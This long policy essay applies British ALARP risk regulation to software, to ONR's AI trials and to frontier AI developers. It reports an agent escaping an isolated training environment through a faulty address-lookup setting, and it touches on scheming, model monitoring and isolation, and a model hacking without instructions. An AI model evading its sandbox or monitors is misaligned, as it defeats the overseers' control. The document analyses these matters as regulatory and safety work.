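The CAA produced its guidance more quickly because it did not wait for British experience. It published the guidance in July 2021, eighteen months before the first attempt to reach orbit from Britain. Applicants can also adopt a foreign standard, such as an American one for systems that destroy off-course rockets, if they explain why they chose it and how they will apply it. Under an earlier version of the guidance, also called *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, a practice counts as good only if it is written down or well established in an industry. Until British companies have launched more rockets, they must rely mainly on written rules, most of which other industries and countries developed.

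## How regulators treat software and machine learning

British regulators have developed their practice for software over decades, without the failure rates that engineers collect for pumps and valves. A pump fails because a bearing wears, and engineers can estimate how often by counting worn bearings. Because software does not wear, its failures come from mistakes in its design or specification, and they recur whenever the conditions that expose those mistakes return. Engineers call these systematic failures.

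Duplicating equipment gives much less protection against systematic failures. Two identical pumps seldom break on the same day, but two copies of a program that receive the same inputs will make the same mistake. It still makes sense to speak of a probability of failure, because nobody knows how often the plant will produce the conditions that expose a mistake, but that probability is hard to determine.

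### What testing can show

Suppose that a computer closes the inlet valve when a petrol tank is too full, and that it fails on a fraction p of the occasions when it has to act. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want to claim, with confidence C, that the failure rate is no higher than p must run enough tests that a system that bad would have a chance of only 1 − C of passing them all. The number they need is:

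n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 99% confidence, n is about 46,000. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for nuclear inspectors, gives the same figure. The table assumes ten minutes per test.

| Failure rate to be shown | Tests without a failure (99% confidence) | Time on one test rig |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 32 days |
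| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 320 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 9 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 46 million | 880 years |

A hundred test rigs would cut the 880 years to about nine. But the result is valid only if the tests resemble the demands the plant will place on the system and occur in the same proportions. Suppose that one real demand in 10,000 is of a kind nobody thought to test, such as an overfill during a power cut, and that the program mishandles it. The program could then pass all 46 million tests and still fail once in 10,000 demands. Testers also need a dependable way to judge whether each result was right. If the system fails a single test, they have to start again, because the earlier results don't apply to the corrected program.

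In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that people want from safety-critical software. Airliner designers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Showing that rate by testing, with 99% confidence, would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years.

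### What ONR accepts instead

ONR highly recommends statistical testing, but it judges nuclear software mainly by how well the developers worked and what independent checkers found.

It calls the evidence about the makers "production excellence". The makers should have followed recognised standards, worked under a modern quality system and tested every function, and people who did not design the system should have checked it. For "independent confidence-building", a team unconnected with the supplier then examines the finished product, preferably by different methods. The team might use static analysis, in which a tool searches the source code for faults without running it. If the team finds many faults, the operator must re-examine the production process as well as correct the faults, because they suggest that the process let others through.

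The operator also has to explain why it has confidence in the system and why further measures are not reasonably practicable. ONR expects the same ALARP argument for a pipe or a valve. If a better safety measure becomes available during the project, the operator should consider whether adopting it is reasonably practicable.

ONR then limits the reliability that the operator may claim on the basis of this work. Without a robust justification, the operator may claim only that the system fails on no more than about three in ten demands. With the best evidence available, it may claim a failure rate as low as 1 in 10,000 demands for any single computer-based system. ONR may accept a lower figure if software engineering improves. It supports the limit by citing international guidance and *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a 1998 study group report published by HSE. The limit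 is also roughly the lowest failure rate that is practical to test for on a single rig.

Sizewell B needed a protection system that would fail no more than once in 10 million demands. Its designers combined a computer-based system, with a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and a simple hardware-based one, with a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates assumes that the systems fail independently. ONR regards it as an open question whether anyone can show this for two complex computer systems, so it generally expects a simple hardware backup where one computer-based system is not reliable enough.

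ONR also warns inspectors about operators who multiply several modest reliability claims together. If three monitoring systems each failed one time in ten and were independent, all three would fail together one time in 1,000. ONR would normally allow the operator to claim only about one in ten for the three combined, unless the operator justified them to the standard of full safety systems.

### Integrity levels in the process industries

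Under the international standard IEC 61508, chemical and oil companies start by setting a numerical target for how reliable a safety function has to be. In the original petrol tank example, an alarm that failed one time in 100 led to a fire once in 4,000 years. An operator who wants no more than one fire in 40,000 years needs an alarm that fails one time in 1,000. That places the alarm in safety integrity level 2, which covers failure probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The standard has four levels, each ten times more demanding than the one below.

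Engineers can calculate from component failure rates whether the alarm's hardware meets the target, but they cannot do this for its software. The standard therefore recommends software design, checking and testing techniques for each level, with stricter ones at higher levels. The overfill protection that petrol depots fitted after Buncefield follows the process industry's version of this standard.

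ONR uses the levels too, but gives less credit for them. It sorts nuclear safety systems into three classes, with class 1 the most important.

| Class | Range of failure rates | Techniques ONR expects | Claim ONR accepts initially | Lowest failure rate ONR accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Level 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Level 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
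| 3 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | Level 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

In each class, ONR initially accepts only the weakest claim that the software's integrity level allows. An operator who wants to make a stronger claim has to supply more evidence, for instance by adding some level 2 techniques to a system built to level 1.

### A qualitative argument with a number attached

Engineers call software "level 2" because of how they developed it, usually without having measured whether it fails less than one time in 100. The number is a convention about how much care each target requires, and ONR quotes a nuclear standard under which software reliability "is usually a qualitative measure". Miller's objection to prediction would apply to anyone who mistook the convention for a measurement.

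A probabilistic safety analysis of a whole reactor needs a value for every important component, including the software, so some analysts have to use a software reliability estimate almost as if it were a measured failure rate. ONR may accept a best estimate with only 50% confidence for this purpose. For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, that would take about 7,000 tests without a failure. A research report for ONR recommends guidance on how independent checks can help analysts produce such estimates. When an analyst multiplies one of these estimates by measured failure rates for pumps, the result looks more factual than it is.

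The argument for software is therefore qualitative, but it produces a number that other people use. The number is most useful as a limit on the reliability an operator can claim for the software. An operator who needs protection that fails once in 10 million demands cannot meet that target by claiming to have written exceptionally good software, and must add a safeguard of another kind. If the plant would be safe enough with software that is only as reliable as the limit, nobody needs to know whether the software is better than that. This reasoning resembles the break-even method, but it fails if the software is worse than the limit, and good development practice alone cannot rule that out.

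### Why machine learning is harder

A machine-learning model follows rules that a training algorithm derives from data, such as thousands of labelled photographs, rather than rules that programmers write. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, explains how this weakens both kinds of evidence that ONR relies on.

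Production excellence relies on engineers being able to write down what the system should do and trace each requirement into the design. Nobody can fully specify what a picture of a cracked weld looks like, and machine learning is probably needed only for tasks that can't be fully specified. The training data in effect becomes the specification, so gaps in the data limit what the system can do. Standards for developing such models are also new and may soon be out of date.

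Independent checkers are worse off too, because they can learn little about how the trained model will behave from reading the code, so they rely mostly on testing. With ordinary software, testers concentrate on boundary cases, such as a tank that is exactly full, because they can usually predict what happens in between. A trained model may go wrong far from any obvious boundary. A person often has to decide the right answer to each test, which makes tens of thousands of tests expensive. Correcting an error is also difficult, because retraining can change the model's behaviour on inputs it previously handled well. Adelard expects almost any change to the training process or data to require complete retesting.

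Adelard concluded that an AI component cannot currently achieve the reliability of conventional software. The operator of a nuclear site may still be able to show that risk is ALARP if the AI removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable. For example, a robot might do a job that now exposes a worker to radiation. The risk could be ALARP if the robot's failures would do little harm and retrieving it would be no more dangerous than doing the job by hand. The case for AI is much weaker where conventional software already does the job reliably and AI would only sometimes do it slightly better.

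This comparison still requires some idea of how often the AI will fail. A companion study, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), rates the risk of using AI without estimating that frequency, which Adelard thought might be hard to determine. It bases the rating on how a failure would affect the plant's safety functions and how easily people or other equipment would notice the failure.

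| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures easy to detect | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures hard to detect | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings are a sensible way to decide where to try AI first, but they ignore how often a model errs. A model that errs every day gets the same rating as one that errs once a decade. The barrier count by one ASSURANCE team had the same weakness, because it ignored how good each barrier was. Adelard itself notes that frequent false alarms can strain operators and other equipment, even when the AI has no safety function.

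Adelard recommends that the industry begin with uses of AI that have little effect on safety, such as predicting when parts need maintenance. The industry could then move on to AI whose mistakes other equipment can catch, and leave fully autonomous systems until later. Adelard thinks AI in reactor control rooms might become justifiable in three to ten years.

### ONR's trial

ONR ran a pilot trial of AI in 2023, when regulators found "limited established relevant good practice" for judging it, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. In September 2025 it announced £261,028 of government funding for a larger trial (ONR, 2025), which ran until March 2026. Both trials used a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies and regulators work through a proposed use together before anyone applies for permission.

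ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the uses of AI that the partners examined. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C wanted AI to inspect X-ray images of welds. Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services wanted AI to help characterise and sort radioactive waste.

In the weld proposal, one model would look for defects and another would decide which of them mattered. A radiographer would review every image with a serious defect but only a sample of those the AI had cleared. The target was to detect 90% of the serious defects with 95% confidence, the current industry standard. By the testing formula, a representative sample of 29 seriously defective welds with none missed would be enough to show this. That is a far easier test than 46,000 trials, though good manufacturing leaves few defective welds for training or testing. The target also has to apply to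 the two models together, because if each caught 90% of the serious defects independently, the pair would catch only 81%.

This modest target is acceptable only because the plant does not rely on the inspection alone. A model that only just meets the target could miss one serious defect in ten, so the operator has to show what else would prevent or contain a leak.

In the waste-sorting proposal, AI would pick out particular items from mixed waste, and a conventional gamma detector would then check their radioactivity. The existing manual process sends no items to the wrong place, while the AI currently detects about 80% of the items it should. The gamma detector would independently check those items, but the safety case would also have to cover what happens to the other 20%.

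The partners drafted mock safety cases around three claims: that they had defined the requirements well enough, that the system met them at the start, and that it would keep meeting them. They also drew on AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method developed at the University of York. An AMLAS argument starts from safety requirements taken from the hazard analysis of the whole system, and then covers the training data, the model, its testing and its use in service.

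ONR found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it did not approve any of them. Whether each could meet safety requirements would depend on its detailed design. ONR stated that the findings were not a formal regulatory position.

ONR decided that operators can keep using established methods of risk assessment for ALARP. They should compare the AI's benefits and dangers with those of the alternatives over the life of the plant. But ONR acknowledged that operators often have little real-world data for this comparison, and that incomplete requirements make it hard to define a failure. It advises stricter controls at first, some of which operators may relax as they learn how often the AI makes errors.

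That is a cautious way to introduce the technology, but it is less specific than ONR's rules for ordinary software. For a class 2 computer system, ONR has a table of the techniques an inspector should expect and how much credit to give them. It has no equivalent table for machine learning, and in 2026 it still described good practice for AI as emerging.

### HSE and the Ministry of Defence

HSE applies the 1974 Act to AI as it does to any other technology, so an employer's duty to reduce risk covers the risks of using AI, including cyberattack. HSE wants to reach a point where AI risk "is no longer novel" and employers manage it like any other. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), a conference paper by a scientist at HSE, proposes adapting traditional risk assessment to AI-driven systems, but the proposal is not HSE policy.

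HSE tells employers that they have a duty but has not yet said what would satisfy it. Good-practice benchmarks are still under development, and HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27. Until then, an employer who wants to rely on good practice for an AI system will have to take most of it from other technologies.

The Ministry of Defence issued its own rules, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in 2024. Its nuclear safety regulator also took part in ONR's trial.

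### A defined task inside a larger system

All these approaches rely heavily on the equipment and people around the AI for safety. For example, a model might adjust the flow into a tank to save energy, while a conventional controller keeps the flow within a range that engineers know to be safe. ONR can judge the controller by its ordinary rules for software or hardware. The model can then be wrong as often as the operator can tolerate, because its mistakes waste energy but do not cause a spill.

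The arrangement works only if someone can define the safe range. Engineers can do that for the flow into a tank, but it is much harder for a chatbot that summarises plant data for the control room, because a false summary may look exactly like a true one.

Operators often propose human supervision for such cases, but a supervisor helps only if they notice the error in time and know what to do. Adelard compares the supervisor to the safety driver in a self-driving car, who has to recognise that the car is driving dangerously before it hits something. People may also stop checking a system that is usually right, or lose the skill to do the job themselves. HSE plans research on this problem in major-hazard industries.

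ONR limited its trial to the easier kinds of machine learning, using models that learned from labelled examples, did a single task and stopped learning before they went into service. A person can check whether a model has found a crack in a weld much more easily than they can check a general-purpose generative model. Adelard thinks a model that keeps learning in service would be infeasible to justify in most cases, because the operator would have to show that every change the model might make to itself was safe.

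ONR expects a fresh assessment when an operator moves even a single-task model to a similar job at another plant, because the original training data may not suit the new conditions and the new plant may rely on the model more heavily. The hazard analysis covers one use in one plant, but the developer of a general-purpose model releases it without knowing most of its future uses.

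## The case for a similar duty on frontier AI

A duty like the British one would require the developer of a general-purpose model to show that it has put every reasonably practicable safeguard in place. The developer could show much of this without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. It would not have to show that every future use of the model will be safe, which it cannot do.

An incident at OpenAI illustrates this. On 20 September 2026 an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was training in an environment that should have had no internet access. It exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but nobody stopped the work for about two and a half hours, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's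 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers. It also has a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and does so automatically if the control itself fails.

Under an ALARP duty, an inspector could ask every other developer how quickly it can stop a model and why it takes longer than 35 seconds. The inspector could ask this without an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, and the developer could usually answer without one.

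### What AI researchers have said about proportionate risk

Researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier AI in about 2024. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) assume that a system is unsafe unless its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. They prefer safety cases to fixed rules where experts don't know which precautions work, where developers know more than regulators, and where the duty would fall on a few companies that can afford it. They think these conditions probably hold for frontier AI, but they are less sure that the risk is high, because experts disagree about it.

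In Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case, the developer has to show that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million. ONR uses the same frequency as its lower boundary for nuclear accidents that kill 100 people or more. Nuclear engineers can build up such a figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but a language model has no comparable parts. The objective was only an illustration, but it shows why an ALARP duty is attractive. Developers could argue about particular safeguards instead of a threshold that none of them could show they had met.

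Safety engineers at the University of York have since applied more of traditional safety engineering to AI. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) do not mention ALARP, but they want AI safety cases to follow established norms, including "risk proportionality". They also want developers to argue that the benefits and the "tolerable residual risk" are distributed fairly among everyone affected. For a general-purpose model, they have the developer take each dangerous capability in turn and argue either that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk.

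One of their examples comes close to an ALARP argument. Researchers trained a model to recommend doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis. A sudden large change in dose can seriously harm a patient. The model recommended such a change in 35% of cases, whereas doctors had made one in 3% of the same cases. After the researchers altered the training to penalise sudden changes, the model recommended them in 8% of cases. The researchers found a dangerous behaviour, reduced it by a practicable method and compared the result with existing practice, without calculating how many patients might die. An inspector applying the British test would then ask why the model still recommended sudden large changes more often than doctors made them.

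The second York paper does name ALARP. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem infinite. They think ALARP eases this difficulty because a developer might still release the model if reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They do not explain how to judge disproportion against an infinite loss, and neither York paper proposes a legal duty.

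Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. A developer trains a model, tests it, finds nothing alarming and argues it is safe to release. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout the design, and tests only add to the evidence of safety. This criticism supports an ALARP duty, which would apply from the start of a project, when changes are cheapest. The duty would also prevent developers from stopping safety work too early. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% in tests, and they say the developer may accept what is left. A British duty-holder could accept it only after explaining why nothing more was reasonably practicable.

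### The legal duties that exist

No law on frontier AI contains the British duty. The European Union's AI Act has the most similar wording, but it applies to a different group of systems, "high-risk" AI such as software that screens job applicants. From December 2027, providers of these systems will have to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design, and the risk that remains must be acceptable. Read literally, the duty to reduce risk by design is stricter than ALARP because it makes no allowance for cost.

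The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks but does not specify how far they must reduce them. A voluntary code of practice adds detail. Companies that sign it write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, estimate the risk in either words or numbers, and go ahead with a model only if it meets the criteria. A signatory can therefore stop reducing risk once it meets its own criteria, whereas a British duty-holder has to continue until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate.

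California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risk. Having a weak framework does not by itself break the law.

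New York's legislature came closer to the British approach. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor signed it that December after agreeing amendments that brought it largely into line with California's law. The amended law is due to take effect in January 2027.

In Britain, section 3 of the 1974 Act might already cover a developer that runs its business there, because the section protects the public. Nobody has tested this in court, and a prosecutor would first have to prove a material risk. Parliament could avoid that dispute by requiring developers to submit a demonstration that risk is as low as reasonably practicable before release, as operators of the larger chemical sites must do before they start up.

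### Candidates for good practice

AI already has guidance or standards at most levels of ONR's ranking of good practice. The EU's code has official backing, although companies can decline to sign it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the EU and Californian rules, draws on the international standard ISO 42001. But that standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so an inspector could not use it to decide whether a particular model needs a second monitor.

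The developers' own policies are more substantive. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve companies with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The policies describe how the companies test models for severe risks, protect them from theft, limit what users can do with them and hold staff to account. A regulator could begin with what these policies share. It would then have to check, as HSE does, that each company had compared the danger with the cost of controls and not simply copied a rival.

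OpenAI's recent measures include some stronger candidates:

- It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation.
- It monitors all output from those models during research, and all use by its own staff in which a model operates software tools.
- It sets teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of the isolation.
- It restricts some advanced cybersecurity and biology capabilities to customers it has vetted.

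Isolation ranks high in the British hierarchy of controls because it works whether or not the model behaves as intended. OpenAI relies on isolation during research for much the same reason. The company does not think alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends) can yet prevent harm by itself. But these are one company's measures, and HSE would want evidence that they suit other developers before treating them as good practice for everyone.

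Good practice for AI would also need revising quickly. ONR still relies on principles it published in 2014. By contrast, OpenAI published a new version of its main safety policy in April 2025 and was rewriting it as outdated by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Such rapid change is a reason not to write detailed safeguards into a statute. Feakins and colleagues similarly object to proposals that would turn safety case arguments into fixed standards. British regulators avoid this problem by putting the detail in guidance, which they can change without new legislation.

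### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI is now building the closest thing to an ALARP demonstration. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model improves by trial and error. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal covers training as well as release, which meets part of the York group's criticism.

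OpenAI has since introduced safety cases. Its November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. These reviews work like the hold points that ONR uses for new reactors, except that OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether to accept it.

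OpenAI also sets the standard that the evidence has to meet. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 policy it is now rewriting, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Like ALARP, this rule does not specify a probability. An internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a committee of the board.

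OpenAI requires additional safeguards when a model reaches a set level of capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Under an ALARP duty, OpenAI would also have had to adopt any reasonably practicable safeguard for models just below the Critical level.

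### Who would have to prove what

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web reported that month that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Section 40 of the 1974 Act puts the burden of proof on the accused instead. If a British employer left out a safeguard and experts were evenly divided over whether it was worth having, the employer would be convicted, provided the prosecution had first proved a material risk. Under Anthropic's bill, a developer in the same position could release its model, because evenly divided experts cannot show that a catastrophe is coming, let alone that it is imminent.

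Section 40 applies to prosecutions, though, and the bill concerns stopping a release in advance. A prohibition notice is a closer comparison. A British inspector can use one to stop an activity without first getting a court's permission. The inspector only has to believe that the activity involves a risk of serious personal injury, which need not be catastrophic. The employer can then appeal to a tribunal.

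Anthropic's approach requires the government to prove a risk that nobody can measure. There is a reason for putting the burden there, since a mistaken ban could cost a company billions and deprive people of a useful product. But under a duty to demonstrate ALARP, a regulator could refuse a release because the developer had not explained why it left out an affordable safeguard.

### A demonstration for an invented model

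Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. All details and figures below are invented.

**Scope.** Customers will use the model on the developer's servers, so nobody outside the company will hold a copy. The demonstration covers training, use by staff and the two years the company expects to sell the model. It deals with three dangers: a customer using the model to attack a hospital or power network, the model breaking into a system without instructions, and a thief copying the model.

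The company compares its safeguards with those its rivals have published and finds three gaps in its own. It monitors only a tenth of its staff's use of the model, it has no central control that can stop every copy, and it would sell the strongest hacking functions to anyone with a credit card. It closes all three gaps. Other companies already bear the cost of these safeguards, so it would struggle to argue that they are impracticable.

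The company then lists further measures it could take. Its worst-case cyberattack would cause £10 billion of damage, including the value of preventing the deaths. With a proportion factor of 10 and a life of two years, the break-even probability for each measure is its cost divided by £200 billion.

| Measure | Cost | Decision | Reason | Does the reason depend on the likelihood of an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
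| Add a second monitor that uses another company's model | £5 million | Adopt | It is unlikely to share the first monitor's blind spots | Only roughly |
| Give customers last year's model unless their work needs the new one | £30 million | Adopt | The old model does most of their work equally well | Only roughly |
| Remove hacking material from the training data | £40 million | Reject | In a trial, the model regained the skill once it could search the web | No |
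| Have a person approve every command the model issues | £300 million | Replace | Reviewers stopped reading. They caught more planted attacks when they approved only commands that affected other people's systems | No |
| Delay the release by six months for more outside testing | £1 billion | Reject | Selling only to vetted customers for six months would remove most of the same risk | Yes |

The second monitor has a break-even probability of 1 in 40,000 a year. If the experts' estimates of how often it would prevent an attack range from once in 100 years to once in 5,000 years, the company has to adopt it despite their disagreement, because every estimate is above the break-even probability. The company rejected filtering training data because it did not work, and replaced approving every command with something that worked better. Neither decision depended on how common attacks were.

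An inspector would concentrate on the delay, which has a break-even probability of 1 in 200 a year. Under the precautionary rule, the company can reject the delay only if even the most pessimistic credible expert thinks that, with the other measures in place, it would prevent less than one attack in 200 years. The inspector should also challenge the company's estimate of the cost. Like an oil company that can sell its oil later, the company should count only the sales it would lose for good. If half the £1 billion would still arrive, but six months late, the cost falls to £500 million and the break-even probability to 1 in 400 a year. The company would then have to show that the delay would prevent less than one attack in 400 years. If it could not, the inspector could let it sell to vetted customers but hold back the general release until the tests were finished.

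The company doesn't need to estimate likelihood to define the scope, find the gaps, draw up the list or reject measures that fail in trials. It needs a rough lower limit on the likelihood to justify the cheap measures, and a better estimate only for the expensive one. This works partly because the loss is capped at £10 billion. If the company added a fourth danger, that people might permanently lose control of AI, it could still compare itself with other developers and search for the same kinds of safeguard, but it could no longer use the calculation to decide when to stop adding safeguards.

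### What developers and the public would gain

A developer that trains its models offline and pays people to watch them has costs that a less careful rival avoids. An ALARP duty would reduce this disadvantage, because once a regulator recognised those safeguards as good practice, the rival would have to match them or show that its own approach was as safe. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI asks governments to establish "consensus safeguards today" and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow. It also supports mandatory national requirements and wants to write industry standards with other leading developers. OpenAI has an interest in binding its competitors to measures it has already paid for. That is a reason for someone else to decide which measures become good practice, though the proposal may still be right.

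The ratchet that Fingleton criticised in the nuclear industry would be easier to justify for AI, because each generation of models can do more than the last. A safeguard that was excessive for a model that wrote poor code may be too weak for one that can hack into a bank's computers.

Developers would also have to explain the measures they left out. They already publish "system cards", which report a model's test results and some of its safeguards, but a reader usually cannot tell which other measures the company considered or why it rejected them. Outsiders rarely see the kind of information in the right-hand columns of the invented table. With that information, an inspector could notice that one developer had called a measure impossible while another was already using it.

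Above all, uncertainty would count against the company that creates the risk. A developer that has to justify each omission saves money when a trial shows that a safeguard is useless or better evidence shows that a danger is small. If the government has to prove an imminent catastrophe instead, the developer gains little by investigating dangers, because it might give the government its evidence. The developer also has the models, the staff and the test results, so it can usually find out more easily than anyone else. In *Davies*, the Court of Appeal gave a similar reason for upholding section 40.

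## The case that such a duty would fail for frontier AI

A developer could justify each decision to leave out a safeguard and still be running a risk that the public ought to refuse. British operators must reduce risk whatever its level, but an operator whose risk is above the upper limit of what is tolerable cannot keep its plant open by showing that it has done everything reasonably practicable.

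### Whether the risk is tolerable

HSE's upper limit for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it is the same as the chance of it happening. That chance would therefore also have to be below 1 in 10,000 a year, which nobody can show for the most capable models.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI. They point out that a collapsing bridge cannot kill a billion people, whereas developers of frontier AI do not know how bad the worst outcome could be. They reviewed five companies' safety frameworks, dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none stated how much remaining risk was acceptable. Anthropic's framework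 left out highly persuasive models because the company did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues would accept leaving out a danger because it was estimated to be below some figure, but not because it was poorly understood. They want companies to publish a number, even if it is a guess, so that others can challenge it.

They also think that if anyone built superintelligence with today's understanding, disaster would be the most likely outcome. Even a regulator that doubts them would have a problem. If it gives them a 1% chance of being right about a model due next year, and takes "most likely" to mean at least an even chance, the risk is at least 1 in 200, which is 50 times HSE's limit.

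But a published guess would not show that the risk was tolerable either. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare limits on risk itself (risk thresholds) with limits on what a model can do (capability thresholds). A risk threshold might say that a model must not raise the chance of a certain cyberattack by more than a given number of percentage points. They think risk thresholds are the best kind of limit in principle. But they also think that current risk estimates are too unreliable to determine decisions, and that companies would have an incentive to produce low ones. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

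A capability threshold can sometimes settle whether a risk is tolerable without a probability estimate. If a model cannot give useful help with a biological weapon, it cannot contribute to a catastrophe in that way. This argument works for weaker models but fails for a model like OpenAI's Astra, which has already reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards will hold, so the size of the remaining risk matters again.

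Governments and companies have accepted the idea of a limit on risk more readily than they have set one. In 2024, 16 developers committed in Seoul to defining thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the company frameworks that followed and a civil society campaign for internationally agreed "red lines". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also covers how to write thresholds into regulation. Yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because phrases such as an "acceptable" level of risk left the company to decide how much risk to accept. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers still mostly use capability thresholds.

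So the objection succeeds for the strongest models. Someone has to decide whether the risk is tolerable, and an ALARP demonstration does not help them decide.

### Losses with no upper limit

When the possible loss is unlimited, the break-even probability falls to zero, so gross disproportion cannot give developers the stopping point that Feakins and colleagues hope for.

An inspector can still use the duty to decide what a developer should do next. Suppose one safeguard costs £10 million and would prevent one catastrophe in 1,000, while another costs £50 million and would prevent one in 2,000. The first prevents ten times as much harm per pound, however large the loss from a catastrophe, because the size of the loss cancels out of the comparison. The inspector still needs a rough idea of how well each safeguard works.

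Developers might also count the benefits that would be lost in a delay. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping people find treatments for diseases. If a six-month delay leads to deaths, it is no longer obvious that safety should always win. But counting these benefits adds a second huge quantity that can't be measured, which doesn't help an inspector who needs an answer. The decision to stop has to come from outside the calculation, and probably from a government when the risk falls on everyone.

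### Practice set by competitors

In the chemical industry, inspectors can usually rely on good practice instead of estimating the risk. But in AI, the companies writing the practice are racing one another. Some worthwhile safeguards might not appear in any company's policy, because each company fears falling behind if it adopts them alone.

Developers also often judge a model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk. If each of ten successive models adds 20% to the risk from the one before, each increase looks small, but the risk ends up at more than six times its original level.

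A "high-assurance" safety case is a thorough argument that an AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. Some AI safety researchers doubt that competing companies could make one if AI overtakes the best human experts within a few years. A company would have to protect the model from theft by the most capable states. It would also have to rule out scheming, which current methods probably cannot do. A company that paused until it had solved both problems could fall behind the frontier, and if it considers itself more careful than its rivals, it may think that pausing would only put them ahead.

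British regulators have some defences against weak practice, since HSE vets a custom before recognising it and ONR ignores whether a particular operator can afford a measure. A shared duty would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". If every developer had to pause in the same circumstances, none would fall behind the others by doing so, at least within the countries that imposed the duty.

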